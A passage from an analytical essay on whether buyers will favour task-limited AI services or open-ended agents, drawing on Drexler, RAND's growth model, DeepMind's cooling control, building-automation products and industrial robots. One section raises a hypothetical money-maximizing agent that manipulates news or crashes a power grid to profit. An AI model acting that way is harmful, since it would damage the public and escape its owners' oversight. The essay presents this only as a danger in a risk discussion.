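The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a related view of how developers produce intelligence. Barak divides a system such as ChatGPT into a very large model, trained to predict the next piece of text from a fixed body of data, and a light "adapter" that turns the model into a chatbot or an agent. Barak estimated that the large model accounted for 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5. Training a model takes an enormous number of small adjustments, too many to make by having the system act and wait for a reward each time. On this view, nearly all the intelligence of a share-trading agent built on GPT-4 would come from a model that had learned by prediction.

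Barak expects agents and predictive models to specialise in different work, and says that separating them doesn't solve the problem of making AI safe. Barak doesn't claim that agents are useless, that nobody will build them, or that people must always stay in the loop, and doesn't think a society could get the same economic benefits from tools alone. Barak and a co-author had earlier explicitly allowed for AI systems that drive cars, write code and execute trades.

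The position therefore gives little evidence about which products will sell. If anything, it suggests that agents will be easy to build, because a developer who already has the large model needs to add only the adapter. One of Barak's critics argued similarly that a predictive model is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes developers to do so. The 99.9% figure describes a model from 2022. Developers have since put much more of their computing into training by reward, so the predictive share is probably lower now.

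### A buyer for "earn money"

An objection to Drexler is that some people would pay for an agent with an open-ended instruction to make them money. One critic concedes that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but argues that a person who just wants more money would gain enormously from an agent that found its own ways to get it with little or no supervision. Such an agent could work entirely through online accounts, without a body.

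Drexler foresaw such systems and thought it possible, or even likely, that people would build "money-maximizers". He imagines one with internet access that learns from rewards it receives when money flows into chosen accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make it fall. He discusses such systems as dangers and as tools for bad actors. The danger is a reason to restrict them, but dangerous products can sell well, especially if other people bear most of the losses.

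The investor Peter McCluskey offers a better commercial reply: safer designs would usually earn as much. A trading firm could do all the learning and make all the strategic decisions before switching the system on, while people still had time to take part. The system could then react only to patterns in numbers, without any goal about what the numbers represented. McCluskey would not trust a human-level AI to choose the whole money-making scheme, because it might not distinguish a scheme that would fail with limited damage from one that would collapse as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did. But McCluskey admits to having been likely to choose a dangerous scheme when less experienced. So there is some demand for open-ended money-making, and its size depends partly on how well buyers understand the risk.

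### Combining services

Suppose a company wants to launch a bicycle lamp. It can buy market research, a design, a search for suppliers and an advertising campaign as separate services. If the prototype fails in the rain, someone has to decide whether to change the design, change the supplier or give up, and the right choice depends on what has happened so far. If a manager decides, the company is using services as Drexler describes. But software that makes such decisions for six months and chooses its own methods is pursuing a long-horizon goal, even if each service it uses is short.

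Drexler answers that coordination is also a service that breaks down into bounded tasks, such as choosing systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality. His list of high-level services includes long-term planning. He also concedes that people could combine services into a full AGI agent, and that no "bright line" separates the two. This makes the model flexible but harder to test, because if a six-month planner counts as a service, its commercial success isn't evidence against the claim that markets will favour services.

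Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) is sympathetic to the services model but raises further doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need something like common sense. Drexler answers that a system can have broad knowledge and still provide a service. Alexander also asks whether agents might be easier to train than services. A developer might let systems train themselves in simulated worlds, and agent-like drives might emerge before the developer noticed or objected. Drexler responds to this kind of worry by arguing that developers can apply skills from open-ended training to bounded tasks, and that human-like skills don't imply human-like goals.

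Alexander thinks that if an agent with broad goals would be more effective than a set of services, people will eventually feel pressure to build it, and he says he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Whether that pressure arises depends on whether the services are less effective, and the cost of the people who direct them is one thing that could make them so.

McCluskey uses an imaginary pizza company to show how much effort close control takes. The owner starts by making every decision and telling the cooks to follow the recipe exactly. With a few hundred employees, close control is still possible but takes most of the owner's attention. With thousands, the owner has to delegate, and wants employees who can balance taste against health without instructions for each case. At that size the owner might still limit long-term development to a few per cent of the company's resources. An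 investor with shares in many companies has even less control, and tends to reward whichever ones promise the highest future profits, without trying very hard to predict what they will spend on research.

The same arithmetic would apply to AI. If each service needs an hour of direction a week, one person can direct about forty, but four thousand would need a hundred people. A system that accepted one broad goal and directed the services itself could save most of those salaries. McCluskey therefore expects developers to be tempted to give systems broader goals and longer horizons to reduce the cost of monitoring and guidance, and calls such systems more "agenty". The temptation comes from the number of decisions, so it would be the same for a software company as for a fleet of delivery robots.

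However, McCluskey notes that services with clearly defined roles can be easier to debug and build on, and that better software could help one person direct more of them, but is unwilling to bet that these advantages will keep human-controlled services competitive. Assuming the leading developers are fairly responsible, McCluskey expects human-level services to arrive a few months to ten years before human-level systems with broad goals. If so, Drexler may be right that task-limited services will come first but wrong that they will remain competitive.

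### What language models changed

In 2019 the evidence for specialised systems looked strong. Alexander pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs. He compared them to the car, the crane and the gun, which people built as separate machines even though one human body can run, lift and fight. Drexler thought it implausible that training a single system by reward would be the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving.

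A single large language model could later translate, write software and answer medical questions. When Drexler reassessed the report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He said language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would be too complex. He also thought these models might make general agents easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build such agents.

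Drexler kept the economic conclusion, saying that he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents would be more valuable. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so a general model could still supply a limited service. A company that asks a language model to translate a contract, for example, is using a system with broad abilities for a narrow goal. Drexler had similarly argued in 2019 that a translation system could benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry while doing nothing but translating.

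In his reassessment, Drexler therefore gives up much of his case against general abilities but keeps his case against general goals. But cheap general models also weaken a distinction he could draw in 2019, when he could say that an AGI agent required conceptual breakthroughs while services grew out of ordinary engineering. If the same model can power both, buyers' preferences matter more. The reassessment also predates the wide use of programming agents that work for hours, so his statement that "we seem to be in an AI-services world" describes an earlier market. He expected the services that people deal with directly to become functionally equivalent to general agents, though easier to monitor and control, so a buyer might not notice the difference.

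### Sales that would count against Drexler

The following purchases, some imaginary, show what kind of sale would count against the claim that buyers have no compelling reason to want AI systems with broad goals.

| Purchase | Controls hardware? | Goal | Evidence against Drexler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that repeats one weld | Yes | Short and fixed | No |
| A ride in a driverless taxi | Yes | One trip to a chosen address | No |
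| Software that spends a day repairing a specified fault | No | Long, with a clear end | Weak, unless the buyer also leaves the aims open |
| Software told to build up a profitable business over five years | No | Long and open | Yes |
| A robot told to run a farm for ten years | Yes | Long and open | Yes |

The repair job is the hardest to classify. It may require hundreds of decisions that depend on earlier ones and leave the method to the software, which makes it strong evidence of demand for software that works over a long horizon. But it also has a stated purpose, a budget and a test of success, so Drexler could call it a service. Sales of such software would count more clearly against his argument if customers stopped specifying which faults to fix and asked it to make the whole product succeed.

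Sales figures would also need a comparison, since a customer might buy an open-ended agent only because nobody yet sells a service for the job. Drexler's claim concerns a world with a comprehensive range of services. The best evidence would come from customers who could get the same work from separate services at a similar price but repeatedly paid for the agent because it chose the intermediate goals itself. Even this would not refute Drexler's narrower claim about self-modifying agents if the agent's software stayed fixed between tested updates. That claim would be refuted only if buyers preferred a system that rewrites itself while they are using it.

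## RAND's growth model of a tool economy and an agent economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how an economy's growth would differ if AI systems were agents rather than tools. Gwern and Drexler disagree about which kind buyers will prefer, but neither estimates the effect on output. The report, which cites Gwern's essay as the case for agents, compares two hypothetical futures. In "Tool World", AI only ever assists people. In "Agent World", AI can replace people in any job, including research, and companies can run as many AI workers as their computers will support. On average, the economy in the model grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World than in Tool World.

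That looks like strong evidence for Gwern's side, though its strength depends on what Sytsma's agents can do that the tools can't, and the two differ in several ways at once.

### How the two economies produce output

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce from its inputs. Sytsma's formula for Tool World is:

Y = K^α (A L_H)^(1−α)

Y is total output, or gross domestic product (GDP). K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, L_H is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do. The exponent α is capital's share of output. Sytsma sets it at 0.35, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.65%.

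Agent World adds one term:

Y = K^α [A(L_H + ωL_AI)]^(1−α)

L_AI is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace in production. Sytsma varies ω from 1 to 10. The model adds the two kinds of labour together, which makes them perfect substitutes. If ω is 2, one agent can replace any two workers, whether programmers or roofers, without reducing output, and this remains true until no human workers are left.

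Tools don't appear in either formula. They raise output only by helping researchers, whose discoveries raise A. In Tool World, research effort is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1 + ψ_tool, where ψ_tool is between 0.1 and 0.9. In Agent World, it is the number of human researchers plus ψ_agent times the number of AI researchers, where ψ_agent is between 1 and 20. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

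This puts Tool World at a disadvantage in the comparison. A program that lets an accountant finish work in half the time adds nothing to output in this model, because accountants don't do research. Yet Sytsma bases the range for ψ_tool on estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in various occupations. If tools made every worker 14% more productive, the Tool World formula would immediately give about 9% more output, but in the simulations, Tool World's GDP in 2045 is only 3% above that of an economy with no AI.

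### Where the agents come from

Companies in Agent World get agents by buying computing hardware. The number of agents is L_AI = χK_c, where K_c is the stock of hardware and χ is the number of full-time agents that one unit of hardware can run. Sytsma bases χ on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and varies it a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01. The share of GDP spent on new hardware ranges from 0.3%, roughly the level in 2025, to 10%. Computing gets 15% cheaper each year, so by 2045 the same money buys about 26 times as much.

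From some year between 2026 and 2030, χ can also rise as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma calls this self-replication, because it represents the possibility that agents will build or improve more agents. By 2045, it multiplies the number of agents per unit of hardware by about 1.4 at the weakest setting used in the runs and about 26 at the strongest.

### Results, and the size of the economy in 2045

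Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, and each run simulated the years 2025 to 2045. Each run used a new combination of the uncertain values and started both worlds with the same GDP, population, capital and technology.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

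Annual growth is higher in Agent World by 3.8 percentage points on average and 2.6 at the median. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and had little hardware. Another possible reason is that human researchers in Agent World get no help from tools in the research equations, so research can suffer when there are few agents.

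Sytsma variously describes Agent World's GDP in 2045 as three times, about 3.6 times and nearly four times Tool World's. The results table gives 3.55, so 3.6 is the figure to use. "Nearly four times" is closer to 3.68, the ratio of Agent World's GDP to that of an economy with no AI. "Three times" may come from Agent World's growth since 2025, because an economy growing by 5.8% a year triples in 20 years.

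Even 3.55 is much higher than a typical run would give. After 20 years, an economy growing by 5.8% a year is about 2.1 times as large as one growing by 2.0%. With the median rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, the ratio is about 1.7. A few runs in which Agent World becomes several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World pull up the mean.

The size of the gap depends most on χ, followed by spending on hardware and the productivity of AI researchers. Sytsma classes both χ and ψ_agent as "highly speculative", with no direct evidence behind them. Agents add little to growth if they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. If they make up at least 90%, Sytsma gives three different figures for their advantage by 2045: more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points a year.

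### What the word "agent" includes

In the introduction, Sytsma describes AI's direct contribution to production as "robot labor replacing humans", and adds in a footnote that AI labour includes robotics hardware and sensors as well as computing. In the appendix, Sytsma says that ω covers "physical production tasks", and allows AI a higher maximum productivity in research partly because research involves less contact with the physical world.

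Moving from Tool World to Agent World therefore changes at least three things at once. AI works without a person, it gains bodies for physical jobs, and companies can add more of it by buying hardware. The 3.8 points are the combined effect of all three. Sytsma didn't run a version with autonomous software and no robots, or one in which people direct large numbers of robots.

The bodies are also very cheap in the model. The number of agents depends only on computing hardware, and the calculation behind χ counts a brain's operations without allowing for arms, wheels or motors. If χ does cover the bodies, as the footnote implies, their cost falls by 15% a year along with the cost of chips. Real robot prices have fallen much more slowly. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites an estimate that the average industrial robot cost more than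 $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, adjusted for inflation, which is a fall of roughly 5% a year. Over 20 years, a 5% annual fall would leave the price at about a third of its starting level, while a 15% fall would leave it at 4%.

The model has no term for an agent's time horizon. An agent that replaces an engineer would presumably need to pursue a project for months, while one that replaces a parcel sorter might never need to plan beyond the next parcel, but both add to L_AI. Other economists combine mental and physical work in a similar way. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), for example, studies a world in which computing power can do all economically valuable work.

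The model also has no buyers who choose between tools and agents. Sytsma imposes one world or the other and calculates what follows, so the results can't show which kind of system a market would select. Sytsma writes that the results highlight "substantial economic incentives" towards autonomous AI, which is fair if it means the incentives of a government choosing a policy for the whole economy. A company's incentives could be much weaker, because much of the growth in Agent World comes from discoveries that raise everyone's productivity, and the company that paid for the AI researcher would keep only part of the benefit. The company would still gain directly from an agent that did a worker's job for less.

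### The case for a deliberate upper bound

Sytsma lists many of the model's limits. Real economies will mix tools and agents. The assumption of perfect substitution ignores the cost of coordinating agents. It also ignores the ways people and AI can make each other more productive, as studies of existing AI suggest they do. The model leaves out unemployment, energy shortages and rivalry between countries, and it assumes that the agents are already safe. It also assumes that companies reorganise without delay. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, explains that AI's economic effects may take time to appear, as those of electricity did.

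Several of these simplifications are deliberate. Sytsma chose perfect substitution to set "a strong upper bound" on Agent World's growth, so that governments considering restrictions on agents could see the most they might give up. To make up for slower growth until 2045, Tool World would need other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how much one dislikes risk. Anyone who already values the extra safety at more than that can favour Tool World without settling how good agents will be, because less generous assumptions about agents would only reduce the benefits Tool World needs.

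This reasoning supports the case for caution much more than the case for agents, since an upper bound on a gain is not evidence that the gain will be large. The bound could also be too low. Sytsma calculates that if the difference in growth continued after 2045, the safety benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. Sytsma also notes that AI might transform research more than the chosen ranges allow, which could make growth even faster.

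### An example with two kinds of labour

A simple example, which is not Sytsma's, shows how much the result can depend on including physical work. If capital's share is one third, and capital and technology stay fixed, output is proportional to labour to the power of two thirds. If nine agents then join every worker and each does as much as a person, labour rises tenfold and output rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.64.

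Now suppose that labour consists of cognitive work C and physical work P, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When it is below 1, whichever kind is scarcer holds back the total. At 0.5 the formula for total labour is:

L = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

C and P both start at 1, so L is also 1. If C rises to 10 and P stays at 1, L is 1/0.55, or 1.82, and output rises by a factor of 1.82^(2/3), or 1.49. If C grows without limit, 0.5/C shrinks towards zero, so L approaches 2 and output approaches 1.59 times its starting level.

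| Change | Total labour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much of both | 10 | 4.64 |
| Ten times as much cognitive work | 1.82 | 1.49 |
| Unlimited cognitive work | 2 | 1.59 |
| Ten times as much physical work | 1.82 | 1.49 |

With these numbers, an unlimited supply of software agents would raise output by 59%, while agents that could do both cognitive and physical work would more than quadruple it. Adding only physical labour helps just as little as adding only cognitive labour, so bodies have no special advantage in the model.

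The figures are sensitive to the assumptions. With an elasticity of 1, ten times as much cognitive work multiplies output by 2.15, and output has no ceiling. If the two kinds of work were perfect substitutes, output would be multiplied by 3.12. If half the workers began in each kind of work and all the cognitive workers moved to physical jobs, P would double and the ceiling would rise from 1.59 to 2.52. Over time, the extra output would also pay for more machines.

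The example separates cognitive from physical work, but not tools from agents. The formula gives the same result whether the extra cognitive work comes from software that works alone or from tools that make each person ten times as productive.

### Models that separate the two

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats physical embodiment and AI autonomy separately. In its model, output depends on physical machines, including robots, and on the cognitive work that directs them, which people or AI can do. AI can be a tool, do some tasks autonomously or replace people in all essential tasks. The model can therefore describe an economy with many robots under human direction, or one with highly autonomous AI and few robots.

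Kording and Marinescu build a more detailed model of this kind, in which output is:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1−τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the output of physical work and I is the output of "intelligence" work, meaning work that people or AI can do remotely, so surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require. The weight τ on physical work is 0.20, and ρ is −0.67, giving an elasticity of 0.6. Kording and Marinescu can raise the share of intelligence tasks that AI does in place of people without changing the machinery. This comes close to autonomy without bodies, the case missing from Sytsma's report. When they keep adding AI while holding physical inputs fixed, output levels off.

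The height of that plateau is very uncertain. If P and I both start at 1, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by τ^(1/ρ), which is about 11 when τ is 0.20. The other weights RAND tries, 0.35 and 0.10, give about 5 and 32. The equal weights in the simpler example make bodies look more important than a weight of 0.20 does. RAND picked 0.20 to illustrate a pattern in wages. Nobody had directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence work, so RAND borrowed a figure for capital and labour in American manufacturing. With an elasticity above 1, there would be no plateau. The model therefore gives good reason to expect physical work to matter, but it is a poor guide to how much.

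In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues consider only AI's effects on cognitive work and assume no rapid advances in robotics. Cognitive occupations employ about 62% of American workers, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, as in the example above. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than without AI and is growing by 15% a year. So even with an elasticity of 0.5, growth can be very fast for a while without new robots, partly because capital expands and displaced workers move into other jobs. They present the scenarios for comparison and don't assign them probabilities.

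RAND's equations can also be used to compare assistance with autonomy while leaving robots out. In the middle scenario, AI does or assists with 12% of the economy's tasks in 2030, and it replaces the worker in three quarters of them. This raises output per worker by about 9%, leaving aside unemployment and faster research. If AI were used as widely and cut the cost of each task by as much, but only assisted people, the same equations would give about 4.6%. The second figure is a new calculation from RAND's formulas, not one of RAND's results. The comparison suggests that autonomy could add substantially to output even without bodies, because capital can expand to do work that would otherwise need a person. The difference would be larger if working alone also saved the time spent waiting for approval, and smaller if it led to expensive mistakes. But "autonomy" here means only that AI replaces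 a worker in a task, and the task could be short.

The models disagree most about research. Sytsma's measure of research effort counts researchers but not laboratories or equipment, and large numbers of AI researchers can eventually speed up growth dramatically. Korinek and colleagues expect physical tasks to hold research back. Even in their extreme scenario, faster research leaves technology only 0.6% ahead of its usual path by 2030, which they consider a likely lower bound. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a middle position, weighting cognitive labour at 0.7 in research and physical inputs at 0.3. Under its formula, ten times as much cognitive labour gives about five times as much research effort. Research effort has no ceiling, but if physical inputs don't grow, cognitive labour has to grow 43% faster to match the rate of progress when both grow together.

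Bodies may also arrive much later than autonomous software. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model so that physical work takes more computing power to automate than cognitive work. In its numerical example, computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years, but all the physical work only after about 92. Those dates imply that physical work needs about ten million times as much computing power, so the long delay results largely from the model's assumptions. For the 80 years in between, software would do the cognitive work while people still did physical jobs. Neither of Sytsma's worlds includes this combination.

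## Google's data-centre cooling: control of hardware without a longer goal

Between 2016 and 2018, Google switched its AI system for cooling data centres from recommending settings to applying them itself, a kind of choice that the growth models leave out. The system's aim was still to use less energy without letting the servers overheat, so the change comes close to an experiment in removing human approval.

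### From recommendations to commands

A large data centre removes heat from its servers with pumps, chillers and cooling towers. These machines interact in ways that simple formulas capture poorly, and the best settings change with the weather. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory under the same ownership, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted the site's energy efficiency under different settings. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could rule out settings that would break the site's operating limits. Operators vetted the system's recommendations and carried them out.

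Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that replaced this arrangement. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected new sensor readings, and its neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded combinations that would break its safety limits or whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. From the rest, it chose the combination with the lowest expected energy use and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against separate limits before applying it.

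The idea came from the operators, who said the recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. At the new system's pace, an operator would have had to consider 288 sets of settings a day. The operators complained about the labour, whereas Gwern puts more weight on delay.

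Operators no longer approved each setting, but they still wrote the safety constraints that the software had to respect, and they could take over at any time. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including continuous monitoring, an automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI breaks a constraint, and a gradual handover so that the machinery doesn't change speed abruptly. When the AI gives up control, the plant returns to fixed rules of the kind that already run most automated cooling. Like a thermostat, those rules move hardware without human approval. Cooling plants therefore had direct actuation long before Google connected the machinery directly to a system that learned from data.

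### The savings and their baselines

Evans and Gao reported that the 2016 system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, though elsewhere in the same post they wrote "up to 40 percent". They tested it at a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off, and published a graph of a typical day. This reduction cut the site's overhead, the energy that doesn't go to the computers, by 15%. Suppose a site has 12 kilowatt-hours of overhead for every 100 its computers use, and 4.5 of those 12 are for cooling. Cutting the cooling energy by 40% would save 1.8 kilowatt-hours, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the site's total energy use.

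For the 2018 system, Gamble and Gao reported a 12% improvement in the power needed per unit of cooling when direct control began, and an improvement of about 30% nine months later, both compared with the historical record from before AI control. They don't say whether that record includes the period when operators were following the AI's recommendations. If it does, some of the 30% is in addition to the earlier savings.

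The 40% and 30% savings were measured differently, so the gap between them can't be attributed to removing the operators. The earlier figure comes from switching the system on and off at one site, which holds the weather and equipment fairly steady. The later one compares several months with the past, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the savings. Google also kept the 2018 system within a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

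The rise in energy savings from 12% to 30% doesn't show that direct control saves more energy, because the training data also grew over roughly the same period, from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. A system that only made recommendations might have improved just as much with the same data, provided the operators had kept following its advice.

The operators' request is better evidence than any of these percentages. They asked for similar savings with less work, and Google gave up some possible savings to provide direct control safely. But Google was both developer and customer, so the change had no price to indicate its value, and the operators had no rival product to buy instead.

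### Trials in commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful test outside Google's own buildings. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, at a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

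The AI cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other compared with Trane's rules, and it kept within the building managers' limits about as often. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But both trials ran while the weather was changing between warm and cool. The AI saved less on hot days with high demand, when the machines run close to full capacity and it has fewer choices.

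Trane's controller also acted without approval, so the 9% and 13% show what a company might gain by replacing one automatic controller with another that chooses better settings, not what it might gain by removing a person.

Every five minutes, the AI considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Ten neural networks predicted how much power each combination would use over the next 15 minutes and whether it would break any of 24 limits on the sensor readings. The more the networks' predictions for a combination differed, the less likely the AI was to choose it. The AI found some methods that were not in the fixed rules. For example, it sometimes ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, because this saved more power in the chillers than it added in the towers.

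The AI achieved its savings without making two decisions that required planning further ahead. The first was how many chillers to run. To avoid wear, a chiller could turn on or off no more than once every two hours, so this choice meant looking at least two hours ahead. Luo and colleagues wrote rules for it by hand instead of leaving it to the neural networks. The second was the order in which the chillers took turns, which could change only every few weeks. Managing it would have meant predicting weeks ahead, so they left it out of the trial.

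The operators could also still intervene. The AI took control only after someone at the building flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to Trane's rules if the AI broke a limit by too much or found no permissible settings. Either company could also turn the AI off by hand if its choices looked wrong.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Several companies now sell AI that controls buildings directly, but it is hard to tell how many buildings it runs. According to BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste*, Trane bought BrainBox AI, which makes such software, at the start of 2025, and their network includes more than 68,000 buildings. A connected building may only send data, so the number under AI control may be smaller. BrainBox also sells advice, through an assistant called Aria that helps managers and technicians find faults.

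The Californian company R-Zero (2026) adjusts a building's heating, cooling and ventilation according to how many people are inside, and contrasts this with analytics products that need "manual intervention". Most of its customers pay nothing at first and then a fee tied to verified energy savings, so they are paying for lower energy bills, which R-Zero delivers by controlling the equipment directly.

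Russo (2026), in *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use*, reports R-Zero's own figures for a children's hospital facility of 521,000 square feet, where it cut energy for heating, cooling and ventilation by 30% from a pre-project baseline. The reported saving of 23,000 kilowatt-hours implies a baseline of about 77,000, or only 0.15 kilowatt-hours per square foot. That is far too little to heat, cool and ventilate a hospital building for a year, so the test probably covered a short period or a small part of the site.

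The business seems to be growing. In late November, Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) reported that R-Zero had signed contracts for another 5.5 million square feet in about three months, equal to roughly ten facilities the size of the hospital's. Other products are at an earlier stage. Axiom Cloud (2026), which already managed refrigeration for grocers, tested its software for automatically fixing wasteful rooftop-unit settings at only 17 facilities before launching it in June. Honeywell's Forge Cognition, which both advises operators and coordinates actions by itself, was in a pilot at an Nvidia campus in October, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026).

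Much of this evidence comes from the sellers, so it is better evidence that a market exists than of how large it is. It shows demand for software that controls equipment directly to meet a fixed objective, usually lower energy use at a comfortable temperature. Some of the products plan further ahead than the one Luo and colleagues tested. BrainBox's software, for example, starts cooling a building early when the forecast is hot. But planning for an afternoon is still very different from managing a building's energy for ten years, which would include deciding when to replace the chillers, insulate the roof or change electricity supplier.

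### Whether a reinforcement learner already has a goal

One objection is that these controllers already pursue goals, so their buyers are paying for goal-directed agency as well as control of hardware. Luo and colleagues built theirs with reinforcement learning. The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, calls the learner in such a system an agent and describes it as seeking to maximise rewards over time. Chan and colleagues quote this definition and give Google's cooling as an example of companies using increasingly agentic systems. Neither of Google's posts uses the term "reinforcement learning", but Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one from 2018.

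The objection is correct about goal-directedness in Chan and colleagues' sense. But the 2016 system had much the same objective, and it also found methods new to the operators, who then carried them out. Google's 2018 change made the system's effects more direct without giving it a new kind of goal.

The textbook definition also leaves open how far ahead the rewards extend, which is a choice for the engineers. One common method is to multiply each later reward by a discount factor, so that distant rewards count for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several commercial systems whose horizons differ widely:

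| System | Controls hardware? | How far ahead rewards count |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller tested by Luo and colleagues | Yes | 15 minutes |
| YouTube's video recommender | No | 4 to 10 hours |
| Meta's bidding software for advertisers | No | Until the advertiser's budget runs out |
| Taobao's ranking of new products | No | Several days, with each day counting half as much as the one before |

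Meta's software multiplies rewards by 0.9998 for each minute of delay, so a reward a day later keeps about 75% of its weight, while the cooling controller gives no weight to energy use after 15 minutes. The only system in the table that controls hardware therefore also has the shortest horizon. According to the same survey, YouTube's published experiments didn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead on the gains, which makes them weaker evidence for long horizons than Gwern presents them as.

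A better version of the objection concerns learning. In about 5% of its decisions, the cooling controller tried a promising setting whose effect was uncertain, then used the results to improve later choices. By Gwern's reasoning, such exploration is worthwhile only over a long enough horizon. But Luo and colleagues fixed both the rate of these experiments and the formula for choosing them, and they retrained the networks every day on the new data. The controller did not calculate that wasting some power one afternoon could reduce power use over the following month. If it had planned its experiments this way, it would have been pursuing a longer goal with the same pumps and chillers.

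## Factory robots and humanoids

Industrial robots are a much older and larger market than AI for controlling cooling plants. Like that AI, they act directly on the physical world, but they also have bodies. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), a trade association that collects the industry's statistics, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn. A robot arm can meet this definition without choosing what to do.

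### Arms that repeat a path

To set up a welding arm, an engineer might guide it to a series of positions along the seam of a car door and save the angle of every joint at each position. The controller calculates the movement between positions. If a joint has to turn from 20° to 50° in one second, the controller sets a new target angle every few milliseconds, compares it with the angle measured by a sensor, and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference. After the last position, the arm returns to the start and waits for the next door.

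A factory welding arm works without a person approving each weld, but it does not plan. Some arms use a camera to find a part that has arrived slightly out of place. The correction shifts the arm's path by a few millimetres but doesn't change the order of the steps.

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That brought the number in use to 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. China installed 354,000 of the 2025 total. The biggest buyers there were electronics companies, with 96,400 robots, followed by carmakers and the metal and machinery industry, with about 79,000 each, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest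 industrial robot market* (2026).

Chan and colleagues called these machines autonomous but without agency. Their sales are strong evidence that manufacturers will pay for robots that act without approval, and they also show that a robot can succeed commercially while barely pursuing goals. They don't show that manufacturers would reject a robot arm that planned its own work, because for most of this period nobody could sell them a good one.

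### How a vision-language-action model works

Humanoids are roughly human-shaped robots intended for places built for people. Their main attraction is that one body could do many jobs. Programming every path by hand is impractical for such a range of work, since the positions of objects such as boxes in a warehouse or cups in a kitchen keep changing. Many developers therefore use a vision-language-action model, or VLA. They take a model that has learned from images and text and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, until it produces movements instead of words.

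*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes one such model. It controls a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base, using images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists and the positions of its joints. The model outputs 30 actions at a time, each consisting of 21 numbers: three for the base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper. The training recordings contain about 30 frames per second, so each batch of actions covers roughly one second. The robot carries out part of the batch, and the model then computes the next one from new images and joint positions.

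The model learns to produce these batches through "flow matching". During training, the program takes a batch of movements a from a human demonstration and a batch of random numbers ε, and blends them:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

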